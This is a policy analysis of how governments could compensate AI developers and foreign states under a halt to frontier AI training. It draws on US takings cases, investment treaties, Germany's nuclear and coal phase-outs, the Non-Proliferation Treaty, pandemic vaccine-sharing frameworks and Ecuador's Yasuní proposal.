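When a restriction leaves the owner in possession, American courts usually consider how much the owner loses, whether the restriction upsets expectations the owner relied on when investing, and what sort of action the government has taken. This test comes from a 1978 Supreme Court case about Grand Central Terminal in New York. The station's owner, the Penn Central railway company, wanted to put a 55-storey office block on top of it, for which a developer had promised at least $3 million a year in rent. The city refused because the station was a landmark. The Court found no taking, since the company could still run the station as it always had and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

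A developer under a halt could likewise keep selling its existing models. Its loss on the example cluster is $1.8 billion over two years, or 20% of the chips' remaining $9 billion value. The justices in Penn Central cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of a property's value and received no compensation. Even the 30% fall in the example company's share price is well below those losses.

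The developer's lawyers would try to define the property more narrowly. The loss is a third if the property is only the training share of the cluster, and could be total if it is the half-trained model. Courts usually resist such narrow definitions, because anyone can make a loss look total by counting only the part the rule affects.

The developer's expectations are also a weak point. The Court accepted in *Horne* that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should know that a new regulation might make their property worthless. AI companies can hardly claim to be surprised by regulation when their own executives call for it. Their best answer is probably that President Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September 2026, so they had reason to think the government wanted them to build.

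The last factor could help either side. A general safety rule usually counts in the government's favour. But a halt would fall hardest on a handful of companies, and courts read the Fifth Amendment as a safeguard against making a few people bear a burden that the whole public should share.

### How long a temporary halt can last

The length of a halt also matters. In the 1980s a planning agency froze almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to stop run-off from clouding the water. Owners of vacant lots argued that a complete ban on using land, however brief, always requires payment. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The majority reasoned that the land would recover its value once the freeze ended. They also worried that a duty to pay would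 make officials rush their planning or give up moratoria, which would lead owners to hurry to build before the rules changed.

Chips don't recover in the same way. A 32-month halt would use up 89% of the remaining life of a year-old chip that lasts four years. Chip owners could therefore argue that a temporary ban is nearly permanent for them. The government would answer that the chips can run existing models throughout the halt, whereas the Tahoe owners could build nothing. That answer seems good enough if the halt permits inference and there are customers for the extra capacity.

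The justices refused to set a time limit, but they said that any moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism". They accepted 32 months because a trial judge had found that the agency needed the time. A two-year halt that gave governments time to write safety rules would resemble the Tahoe freeze. A ten-year pause like the one Holliday has in mind would be harder to defend as time for planning.

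Renewals create another difficulty, because the majority left open whether courts should add up a series of moratoria. The three dissenting justices counted the ban as lasting almost six years, including the time a court order kept it going after the agency's own freeze ended, and they thought the owners deserved payment. A halt with a fixed first term, as Finke recommends, would raise the majority's open question each time governments extended it.

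### What American law leaves unsettled

The gold-mine ruling relied heavily on the war. The justices wrote that wartime economic limits are "insignificant" beside the uncompensated loss of life that war demands. Judges might defer in the same way to a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe, but they might ask for more evidence than they did in 1958 because the danger would be a forecast.

Nobody knows how courts would treat the hardwired pause, under which owners would have to retire their training chips. The government normally has to pay when a restriction destroys all the value of someone's land. In a case about a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, one appeals judge applied this rule to trade secrets and another thought it covered only land. Judges could disagree in the same way about chips, and their answer could decide whether a developer recovers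 the full price of a retired cluster or has to pass the three-factor test.

Inspections could also lead to compensation claims. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property when it gave union organisers a right to enter farms, but it made an exception for reasonable inspections that a business accepts in return for a licence or permit. Compensation would be small. When the Court ruled in 1982 that a cable box on a New York landlady's roof was a taking, the state's usual payment for such boxes was one dollar.

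Inspectors might also learn trade secrets, such as how a developer prepares its training data. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since a 1984 case about pesticides, but there are few later rulings. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why AI companies are especially likely to test this area of law. Trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for a model's weights, and a secret loses its protection once the public knows it. xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any of its secrets, and xAI appealed.

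Data-centre investors have started their own cases. National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a $100 million suit against Hill County, Texas, where officials voted 3–2 in May for a one-year freeze on new data centres. The plaintiff says the freeze made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. Its strongest argument may be that Texas counties have no power to impose such a freeze. That argument would not work against an act of Congress, but a similar one might help against a halt that a president ordered without one. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without legislation. A court could likewise strike down a halt ordered without a statute, which would be worse for the government than owing compensation.

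According to the law review article *Per Se Non-Takings*, commentators often observe that owners tend to win when courts apply fixed rules, while governments do much better under the *Penn Central* test. Developers would therefore describe a halt as a seizure or a total loss, and the government would call it a limit on one use.

### Foreign investors and Chinese developers

Foreign investors may also have claims under investment treaties. Most of the world's two thousand or more such treaties let an investor from one member country take the government of another to international arbitration. Arbitrators can award damages for expropriation and for breach of "fair and equitable treatment", a loose standard that investors often invoke when a government reverses its policy. National Law Review advises data-centre investors that treaties may protect them better than domestic law, but only if they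 arrange their ownership before a dispute is foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain cigarette packaging, and arbitrators dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse. Once governments announced talks on a halt, it would probably be too late for a developer to acquire treaty rights, so drafters could count the likely claimants at that point.

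The United States would face few investment treaty claims. It has no investment treaty with China, Japan or most of western Europe. It has a trade agreement with Singapore that allows such claims, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. But American treaties since 2004 generally treat non-discriminatory safety rules as expropriation only in rare cases, and they let a government take measures it considers necessary for its security.

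Other governments have signed investment treaties with looser wording, and American companies own data centres in many of their countries. A halt treaty could bar investors of one member from bringing claims against another, but it could not bind investors from countries that stayed out. Leaving the old treaties may not prevent claims either. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, in 2023, but investments made before then stay protected for another twenty years.

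Chinese developers have weaker remedies at home. The Chinese constitution provides for compensation when the state expropriates private property, and a 2003 licensing law requires officials to compensate a business if they withdraw a valid licence in the public interest. But Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation, and few companies would sue the central government over a policy the leadership had adopted. In July 2021 Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Tutoring companies' share prices collapsed, and the government offered shareholders no compensation.

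The Chinese state does pay when it wants a smooth closure. In 2016 it set aside 100 billion yuan, mainly to resettle workers from surplus steel mills and coal mines. It could support AI developers in the same way, or through cheap loans and public contracts that outsiders would struggle to see. A rule that governments must pay their developers under one schedule would therefore be easier to verify in the United States than in China.

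### Two German closures

Germany has closed two energy industries by law since 2011. It left most of the payment for nuclear power to the courts and fixed most of the payment for coal in advance.

A 2002 law entitled Germany's nuclear operators to generate a set amount of electricity from each reactor before it closed. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by twelve years on average. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 it reversed the decision, and by August a new law had shut eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, with no general compensation.

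E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall went to the Federal Constitutional Court. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, could also use the Energy Charter Treaty, and in 2012 it began an arbitration claiming €4.7 billion. The three companies' combined claims were about €19 billion, according to press reports.

In December 2016 the court upheld the phase-out. Like the American justices in the gold case, the judges found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything. But they ruled that RWE and Vattenfall were owed compensation for electricity quotas from 2002 that they could no longer use. Operators could also claim for money they had spent on their plants between October 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the extension. The judges awarded nothing for the extra output the extension had promised. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, which the court found inadequate in September 2020.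 The government and the companies settled in March 2021 for €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, which dropped its arbitration. Most of the money was for unused quota, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour.

The German government negotiated its coal phase-out before passing the law. The operators of lignite mines and power stations agreed on the main terms in January 2020, and the Coal Phase-out Act of August 2020 set compensation at €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, which operates in eastern Germany. In return, the companies accepted closing dates running to 2038 and gave up their right to sue or go to arbitration.

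Hard-coal plants had many more owners, so the government held auctions. Owners bid the payment they wanted for closing a plant, and the regulator accepted the lowest bids, adjusted for emissions. The price ceiling fell from €165,000 per megawatt of capacity in the first round to €89,000 for plants closing in 2026, and from 2027 the regulator could order the remaining plants to close without payment. For an 800-megawatt plant, the ceiling dropped from €132 million to €71 million and then to zero, so owners had a good reason to bid early. In the first round, the government bought out plants totaling 4,788 megawatts for €317 million, at an average of 40% of the ceiling. One was Vattenfall's five-year-old Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had cost about €3 billion. Vattenfall can't have received more than about €264 million for it.

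| | Nuclear | Lignite | Hard coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure law | August 2011 | August 2020 | August 2020 |
| How the parties set payment | Lawsuits and arbitration, then a settlement | Negotiation before the law | Auctions with falling ceilings |
| Amount | €2.43 billion | €4.35 billion | €317 million in the first round |
| Time from law to agreed sum | 9 years 7 months | None, the law named the sums | Under 4 months for the first round |

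The German nuclear dispute did not delay any closures. A government with reliable courts can evidently shut an industry first and settle compensation afterwards. German taxpayers paid about an eighth of what the companies had reportedly asked for, and the companies had to wait for the money. Bargaining later is therefore attractive to a finance ministry, but much less so to a developer deciding whether to support or fight a halt.

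The lignite sums were agreed quickly, but fixing them was risky because they depended on what the plants would have earned over many years. Rising carbon prices soon made lignite look less profitable and the payment too generous, until the energy crisis of 2022 raised electricity prices and made the payment look small. The European Commission, which polices subsidies, opened an investigation in 2021 and approved RWE's payment only in December 2023, after the company had agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030. A settlement before a halt could meet similar delays if another authority had to approve it, so preparations should include getting that approval.

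Coal owners also had years of notice, which developers would not have under a halt to AI training. A falling price ceiling depends on having several rounds before the compulsory date. Nuclear operators had written quotas that the court could value, and a halt to AI training would have no equivalent. A developer with no written entitlement would be in a position closer to that of an operator claiming for the 2010 extension, for which the judges awarded nothing beyond wasted spending.

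### Choices in a standby statute

Congress could copy the coal model by passing a statute that took effect only when the United States activated a halt. The simplest version would set a schedule of payments using the hardware formula in the previous section. Since a ban on training probably isn't a taking, Congress could choose almost any rate. It would have less freedom to set the rate for seized chips, because judges decide what compensation the Constitution requires and would look to market value.

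A schedule also needs a way to hear complaints without a lawsuit over the whole statute. Musser contrasts the tobacco law, which an appeals court struck down because it provided no compensation, with the pesticide law, which survived and required companies to go to arbitration first and to court only as a last resort. An arbitration clause would therefore protect the halt as well as the budget, and a claims commission could serve the same purpose.

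Congress could repeal the schedule before it was ever used, so a developer that wanted more certainty could ask for a contract. In 1989 Congress changed banking rules and broke promises that regulators had made to savings banks, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breach of contract. A contract with a developer would bind the government in the same way, even if it came to regret the terms. The German quotas from 2002 had a similar effect, becoming the basis for a claim that nobody had planned for.

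Auctions fit a halt less well, because everyone has to stop training on the same day and an auction can't be used to choose who stops. An auction could help the government buy back training chips early, before a hardwired pause made their retirement compulsory, but there would be few sellers. If the government wants to retire 60,000 of 100,000 chips, and three owners hold 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000, the two smaller owners can supply only 50,000. The largest owner knows the government needs at least 10,000 of its chips, so it can ask the maximum price for them. The German regulator avoided this problem in its first round because enough plants were competing. A drafter could include owners of smaller clusters, or set the price ceiling below the scheduled payment for hardware and accept that some rounds will retire fewer chips than planned.

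Under a waiver, a developer is paid only if it gives up all other claims, so the payment has to exceed what the developer thinks those claims are worth. Take the half payment from the previous section, $0.9 billion on the example cluster. If the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of winning the whole $1.8 billion in court, that claim is worth $180 million before legal costs, and it should sign. But it might also hope to recover the $150 billion fall in its share value. A 2% chance of that is worth $3 billion, or about $1.5 billion if the money arrives after ten years and the developer discounts at 7% a year, so it would refuse the offer. A government can make refusal less attractive by stating clearly in the statute that nobody can claim for lost share value or for profit from untrained models, though courts would still decide whether the Constitution allows this.

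The waiver also has to bind lenders and foreign shareholders with treaty rights, who may be able to claim for their own losses even if the developer has settled. The German government obtained waivers from the lignite operators' parent companies as well as from the operators. An AI developer with hundreds of investors would need to collect their consents before the halt, perhaps by writing the waiver into the terms on which it sells new shares.

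Congress could exclude compensation altogether by requiring a licence for training runs above a certain size and having each applicant accept that a halt would end the licence without payment. The public would then pay developers nothing, and developers would take the risk into account before buying chips, as Kaplow argues they should.

Such a condition may not survive a challenge. In *Horne*, the government argued that raisin growers could be required to give up part of their crop in exchange for access to an orderly market. The Court replied that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit for which the government can demand a surrender of constitutional rights. Chief Justice John Roberts set the pesticide case apart because pesticides are hazardous, whereas raisins are a healthy snack. Advanced AI looks more like the pesticide, which favours the condition. Musser notes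 that scholars disagree about how far the government can rely on this reasoning even for trade secrets. The condition would be safest if it covered only the ban on training, since the developer probably has no right to compensation for that anyway. Extending it to the seizure of chips would invite a challenge based on *Horne*.

These clauses work better together. Congress could offer to pay half of the hardware loss of developers that signed a waiver within six months of the statute, and a third for those that signed in the following year. After that, developers would get only what a court might award. For the example cluster, the offer would fall from $0.9 billion to $0.6 billion. New training runs would need a licence that excluded any further claim. Like Germany's falling ceilings, the declining offer would encourage developers to sign early, but its deadlines run from the date of the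 statute, so it would work without advance notice of the halt.

### Whether developers deserve payment

Some would say that developers have no moral claim to compensation, because their own leaders describe the technology as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Musk has made similar remarks. A company that buys equipment for an activity it believes could kill everyone seems badly placed to ask the public for compensation when that activity is halted.

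American law partly supports this view. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, a brewer whose buildings fell in value from $10,000 to $2,500 received no compensation, because the Supreme Court held that a state may stop a harmful use of property without paying for it. In 1928 the Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to save nearby apple orchards without paying for the trees' value. Neither the brewer nor the owner of the cedars had done anything illegal before the rules changed.

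But the executives' warnings concern future systems, and most of the money has gone into chips and buildings that also serve today's customers. Many of those who would bear the loss, such as pension funds and suppliers, never made the warnings. Executives also argue that if they stopped alone, a less careful rival would take their place. Scher and colleagues accept part of this when they call the race a collective action problem, in which each company would have to rely on the others to stop. A developer in that position could sincerely want a halt for everyone and still keep building until one arrived.

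If developers' warnings about AI were used to reduce their compensation, a company that had spoken openly about danger would receive less than one that had denied it. Lawyers would then advise executives to keep quiet, even though governments depend on such warnings to decide when to activate a halt. A statute can avoid this by applying the same compensation rules to every developer, regardless of what its leaders have said.

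Germany paid its lignite companies to secure agreed closing dates and avoid lawsuits. It did not pay because the companies deserved it, since the effect of burning lignite on the climate was well known by 2020. The same reasoning could justify paying AI developers, but only as much as their cooperation is worth.

The objection that developers knew the danger is strongest against claims for profit from the next model, because that profit could come only from the activity the public has decided to forbid. It is much weaker against claims for chips that developers bought legally while the government was encouraging them to build. Paying part of the hardware loss and nothing for the untrained model would take both points into account. A developer whose shares had lost $150 billion would not consider $0.9 billion generous, but its main reason to sign would be that a court would probably award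 it less.

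## Paying states: money or access to existing AI

A state that rejects an offer can stay out of the halt and keep training, whereas a developer that rejects its government's offer can only go to court. A payment to a state therefore has to persuade it to sign the agreement and then to remain in it.

Part of a state's loss is income. If a halt cuts the profits of a country's developers by $20 billion a year, and the country taxes them at the American corporate rate of 21%, its treasury loses $4.2 billion a year, which a transfer of the same amount would replace. Money can also replace most of the lost exports and wages. But governments also want AI for benefits other than income, and money is a poor substitute for some of them.

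### Losses that money can and can't replace

A lead in AI is useful to a government because its rivals don't have it. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules and norms for everyone. It fears that authoritarian governments would use the best models for repression. A government that agrees wants the lead to prevent that, and money from a rival wouldn't prevent it. A halt limits the leading state's loss by freezing the gap between it and its rivals. The state keeps its better models but loses the chance to pull further ahead. That chance matters most to people who, like Parrack, think an advantage in chips grows more valuable as AI improves.

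Giving up a future weapon matters less to the United States or China if the other gives it up too, because neither becomes weaker against the other. No payment would make up for the other side cheating, so each needs reliable inspection more than money.

Some researchers think a government would gain security by halting AI training. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American restraint would benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a near-equal rival would be extremely costly. In a scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, China threatens war if development continues, and Washington accepts monitoring to avoid it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the common assumption that pausing goes against a state's self-interest.

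The disagreement is about whether a government could control a superintelligent system. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned one would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believes this gives up no usable weapon by stopping, but one that expects to control the system and dominate its rivals with it would demand more than anyone could pay.

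Countries further behind would lose a chance to catch up. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China with some AI capacity, could build competitive models by pooling their computing power. It says 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. Suppose such a group would spend $3 billion for a 10% chance of an industry worth $50 billion. Its expected gain would be $2 billion, so a payment of that amount would make up for the loss. But if its members wanted a model that no foreign government could switch off, they would still depend on foreign models after being paid.

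### Sharing chips

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Neither framework was written with a halt in mind, and a halt changes the value of each kind of benefit.

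Recipients can use computing power to train, adapt or run models, and a donor that provides it through the cloud can adjust or withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidizing computing power or creating a shared pool of it, much as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. But under a halt, a recipient could use the same chips to break the agreement.

Gan compares followers that are all six months behind the leader but do research at different speeds because their computing power differs. For each follower, the table shows how quickly it could catch up by cheating and how long the pause would remain worth its monitoring costs to both countries.

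| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Months to catch up, from the start of the pause | Last month in which both would continue |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never |

In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower needs about four times as many chips to go from 13% to 27%. That increase would more than halve how long the agreement lasts. He also assumes that better-equipped followers learn less from the leader, so a state that received chips and kept learning at the old rate would catch up sooner than the table shows. Deterring a follower with as many chips as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could begin a pause, but the follower would again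 be too close within a year. These figures depend on his illustrative inputs, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

Scher and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, because their draft lets countries keep the chips they already own. They admit that a state might then break out quickly, whereas a state without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that when a halt ends, development may restart much faster than it stopped, because chips accumulate while training is banned. It cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff afterwards.

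Donors can avoid most of this by giving away the output of the chips and keeping the hardware where inspectors can watch it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on how the United States could use benefits strategically, suggests offering monitored computing power that recipients can use only to run existing models. Inference-only chips, which the hardwired pause would require anyway, would be safer to export than training chips. A recipient might still prefer a data centre on its own soil, because a foreign government couldn't cut off its access as easily.

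The halt would free up some of this capacity. In the example cluster, chips that cost $0.9 billion a year would stand idle, and a fund that paid half the developer's loss would spend $0.45 billion a year on them and get nothing in return. For another $0.45 billion a year, the fund could buy the capacity at cost and let member states use it to run models. The purchase would replace the developer's hardware compensation, so the fund would not pay twice for the same chips. Electricity would cost extra, and the offer would appeal only to countries with enough internet access to use it.

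### Sharing access to models

Access to finished models is easier to reconcile with a halt, since inference would mostly remain legal. It could also matter a lot to poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month in January 2025, cost at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. They suggest public subsidies or lower regional prices, though some users would disguise their location to pay less. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, so many people would need cables and electricity before they could use a free subscription.

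*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways for a donor to limit what it gives. The donor could offer a specialised medical model, restrict answers to dangerous questions, slow the service down, or share a model one to three generations behind its best. An older model usually loses value quickly because better ones keep appearing, but it would keep its rank among models for as long as a halt to training lasted.

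Access could also give a rival technical knowledge. In Gan's model, if knowledge spread 10% faster from the leader's laboratories, the follower's 12-month catch-up time would shorten by roughly 0.6 months. A drafter can therefore offer more generous access to poor countries without large AI laboratories than to China, whose developers already learn from the outputs of American models.

The harder choice is whether the donor can withdraw access. If it can, recipients have a reason to keep to the agreement, but they also risk losing a service their hospitals or schools have come to depend on. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state that broke its promise could leave recipients more vulnerable than before. Publishing a model's weights removes both that risk and the donor's leverage, since nobody can recall a file that others have copied. As a compromise, a neutral custodian could hold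 the weights of an older model and release them to the members if the donor cut off access without a finding that the members had cheated.

### Sharing revenue

Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend money on whatever they need, including things unrelated to AI. Money also doesn't give recipients more chips for a possible breakout, at least if governments control chip sales. But most proposals for sharing AI revenue would pay least when AI development had stopped.

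Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, developers would promise a share of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year. At a threshold of 0.1% of that, a company would have to earn about $110 billion a year before it paid anything. At the rate of its best quarter so far, Anthropic would earn about $4 billion a year. A halt would stop most developers from reaching the threshold, so a state that signed in return for a windfall would get nothing.

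Another proposal is for a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. This has the same weakness. If the fund held $10 billion of the example company's shares, it would lose $3 billion when the halt began.

A share of current sales is safer. At the pace of the first half of 2026, 1% of Anthropic's sales would yield about $326 million a year, or less than 50 cents for each of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries. If a halt let Anthropic serve customers with 2.25 times as much computing power, but the price of each unit fell by 70%, its revenue would fall by about a third and the 1% share would shrink to $220 million. Drafters who want states to rely on this income would have to guarantee a minimum.

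Dennis and colleagues add that money and technology can have opposite effects on a race. A promise of money makes losing less bad, so a lagging state may stop trying to win. Sharing technology narrows the gap, which in some models of competition could lead a lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Safety research is an exception, because sharing it helps the donor too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every state has an incentive to spread solutions to the alignment problem, much as the United States shared information during the Cold War about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Gan's model, if both countries do the same amount of safety research during a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the payoffs in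 his agreement game keeps the pause worthwhile until month 25.5, instead of month 18.9. Sharing safety research also doesn't shorten the catch-up time, because safety knowledge in his model doesn't speed up training. In practice, safety and capability research overlap, since some methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful.

### Civil nuclear power for states without weapons

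The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model for offering technology in exchange for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to civil nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 kept them, but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Scher describes access to nuclear power as the compensation in this bargain.

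The treaty set no quantities, prices or dates for this exchange, so suppliers could decide the terms later. In 1974 India, which had never joined, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter rules for sales, including sales to treaty members. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, so a state that had stayed out of the treaty and built weapons got much of the civil nuclear trade that members had received for agreeing not to build them.

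A data centre can help a country train a more capable AI model, much as a civil reactor can help it build a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Other scholars dispute how much of this the help caused. Donors of AI would have a better option if inference-only chips proved as hard to convert to training as their designers hope.

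North Korea shows the risk of slow payments in kind. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The target date was 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in 2002. Late that year the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. It had received oil for years, but never the reactors, which would have made the deal worth keeping. Donors can switch on cloud access to models within days, which would avoid that delay.

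Several AI proposals also copy the treaty's restrictions on outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would limit non-members' access to the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses an international body that would certify states, and members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. India's exemption suggests that exclusion may not last once an outsider becomes an attractive trading partner.

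### Vaccine shares before a pandemic

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Laboratories needed the samples to track the virus, which gave Indonesia considerable bargaining power even though it was a middle-income country with little vaccine industry. After four years of talks, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

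The framework sets two kinds of contribution in advance. Companies that use WHO's influenza network together contribute $28 million a year, a sum governments set to cover half of the network's running costs. Manufacturers that want samples of viruses with pandemic potential must also sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, they can donate at least 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate these shares within a range of 5% to 20%.

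A company that made 100 million doses a month and chose both options would donate 10 million and sell 10 million cheaply. Governments didn't have to guess how severe a pandemic would be, because the commitments were percentages of whatever the factories produced. It is less certain that companies would deliver during a crisis, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011 and the framework didn't cover COVID-19.

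The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 extends the idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Governments agreed on these figures but left the contracts to an annex, due in May 2026, and could not open the agreement for signature until they had adopted the annex. They were still arguing over it in early 2026. Many developing countries wanted companies to accept binding terms before receiving samples or genetic data, while the European Union and others worried that this would slow research. Governments evidently found it easier to agree on the percentage than on who would be bound by it and when.

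An AI agreement could reserve a share of computing power in the same way. On the example cluster, ten per cent of the training capacity freed by a halt would be worth $180 million a year at cost. The parties could fix that percentage without knowing how many chips would exist at activation. Each developer could either donate the capacity or sell a larger amount at a discount. Governments would need to write the reservation into training licences or chip sales contracts beforehand, because developers would have little reason to agree to it once the halt had begun.

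### Paying to leave a resource unused

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní national park in the Amazon if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years, roughly half the income Ecuador expected from drilling. The United Nations Development Programme ran a trust fund for the money. Contributors of larger sums would receive certificates that Ecuador promised to repay if it ever extracted the oil, which addressed the risk that it would take the money and drill anyway.

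By August 2013 donors had deposited about $13 million, or 0.37% of the target, and pledged about $116 million in total. Correa ended the offer, and Ecuador began pumping the oil in 2016. Ecuador had asked for about $4.25 a barrel, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the failure. No government had to pay, each could hope that others would, and several worried about setting a precedent for other oil producers. Ecuador had also announced its price before any donor had committed money. In 2023 about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there, without any foreign payment.

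The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, offers every eligible country the same rate of about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest it keeps standing. A country loses the payment on at least 100 hectares for each hectare it clears. The facility plans to fund the payments by investing $125 billion from governments and private lenders, but governments had pledged only about $6.7 billion by the end of the launch summit.

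Yasuní covers about 982,000 hectares. At $4 a hectare, the whole park would earn $3.9 million a year, or $51 million over 13 years, compared with the $3.6 billion Ecuador wanted. The flat rate avoids disputes about what lies underground, since satellites can measure forest, but it would hardly persuade a country with valuable oil to leave it in the ground. Similarly, a flat payment to each state that joined a halt might satisfy a country with no AI industry but would mean little to one with a serious chance of building a frontier model.

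Oil exporters have pursued a broader claim since the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention. Led by Saudi Arabia, they argued that policies to cut emissions would reduce demand for their main export and that they deserved help with the loss. Article 4.8 requires members to consider what action developing countries need, including funding and insurance. It lists countries that depend heavily on fossil fuel income among those affected. The exporters won a discussion forum in 2011 and a committee of experts in 2018, but no compensation fund.

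Oil exporters' losses would also have been hard to calculate. Oil cost about $10 a barrel at the end of 1998, soon after governments signed the Kyoto Protocol, and averaged more than $100 between 2011 and 2013. A payment fixed in the 1990s from forecasts of falling income would have gone to exporters during a boom. Even if climate policy had lowered the price slightly, nobody could have separated that effect from the effects of Chinese growth or wars in the Middle East.

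Countries that supply the chip industry would have a similar claim under the hardwired pause. South Korea makes much of the memory for AI chips, Taiwan makes most of the processors, and the Netherlands is home to ASML. Their exports would fall because of restrictions agreed mainly to constrain developers elsewhere. Unlike oil exporters, who had little control over whether others cut their emissions, these suppliers could make a halt very difficult to enforce. Scher estimates that roughly three factories make the key component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors would need access to them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering partners such as Taiwan money and more American protection.

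### What each state could be offered

The United States would want little from a fund, since it would probably be the largest contributor. China is unlikely to send it cash, even though the follower should pay in the two-state example. The United States would gain more from Chinese consent to inspections and from keeping its larger stock of chips for inference. American companies could also sell the access that other states receive. If the parties spent $5 billion a year on computing power and models for members, and American companies supplied 80%, they would take in $4 billion a year. This is much less than a lost lead might have earned, but it would give Congress a domestic reason to support the budget. Dennis and colleagues found that the US export-credit bank had authorised only about $8 million for AI exports between January 2020 and September 2023, so a programme on this scale would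 be new.

For China, the main benefit would be that the United States stopped too. The scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding access to the previous generation of American models or a direct share of American growth. Access to older models is worth less to a country whose own developers are only six or seven months behind. It would also require a change of policy, since in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their services. *Sharing the AI Windfall* doubts that benefits would be enough, because Beijing might fear that Washington would keep control of a powerful technology and then break its promises. The post argues that the United States may also have to share power, meaning technology, security capabilities or decision rights that change the balance between the two countries.

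Scher and colleagues would give China one of the two founding seats on the council that governs their agreement. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that China stop its advanced AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. This would reduce American security somewhat, but Beijing would probably value it more than a subsidy, and Gan's agreement depends on each country being able to resume. Washington could also relax its export controls on inference-only chips once inspectors had shown that owners couldn't use them for training. Sending ordinary training chips would be a mistake, even as a reward for compliance.

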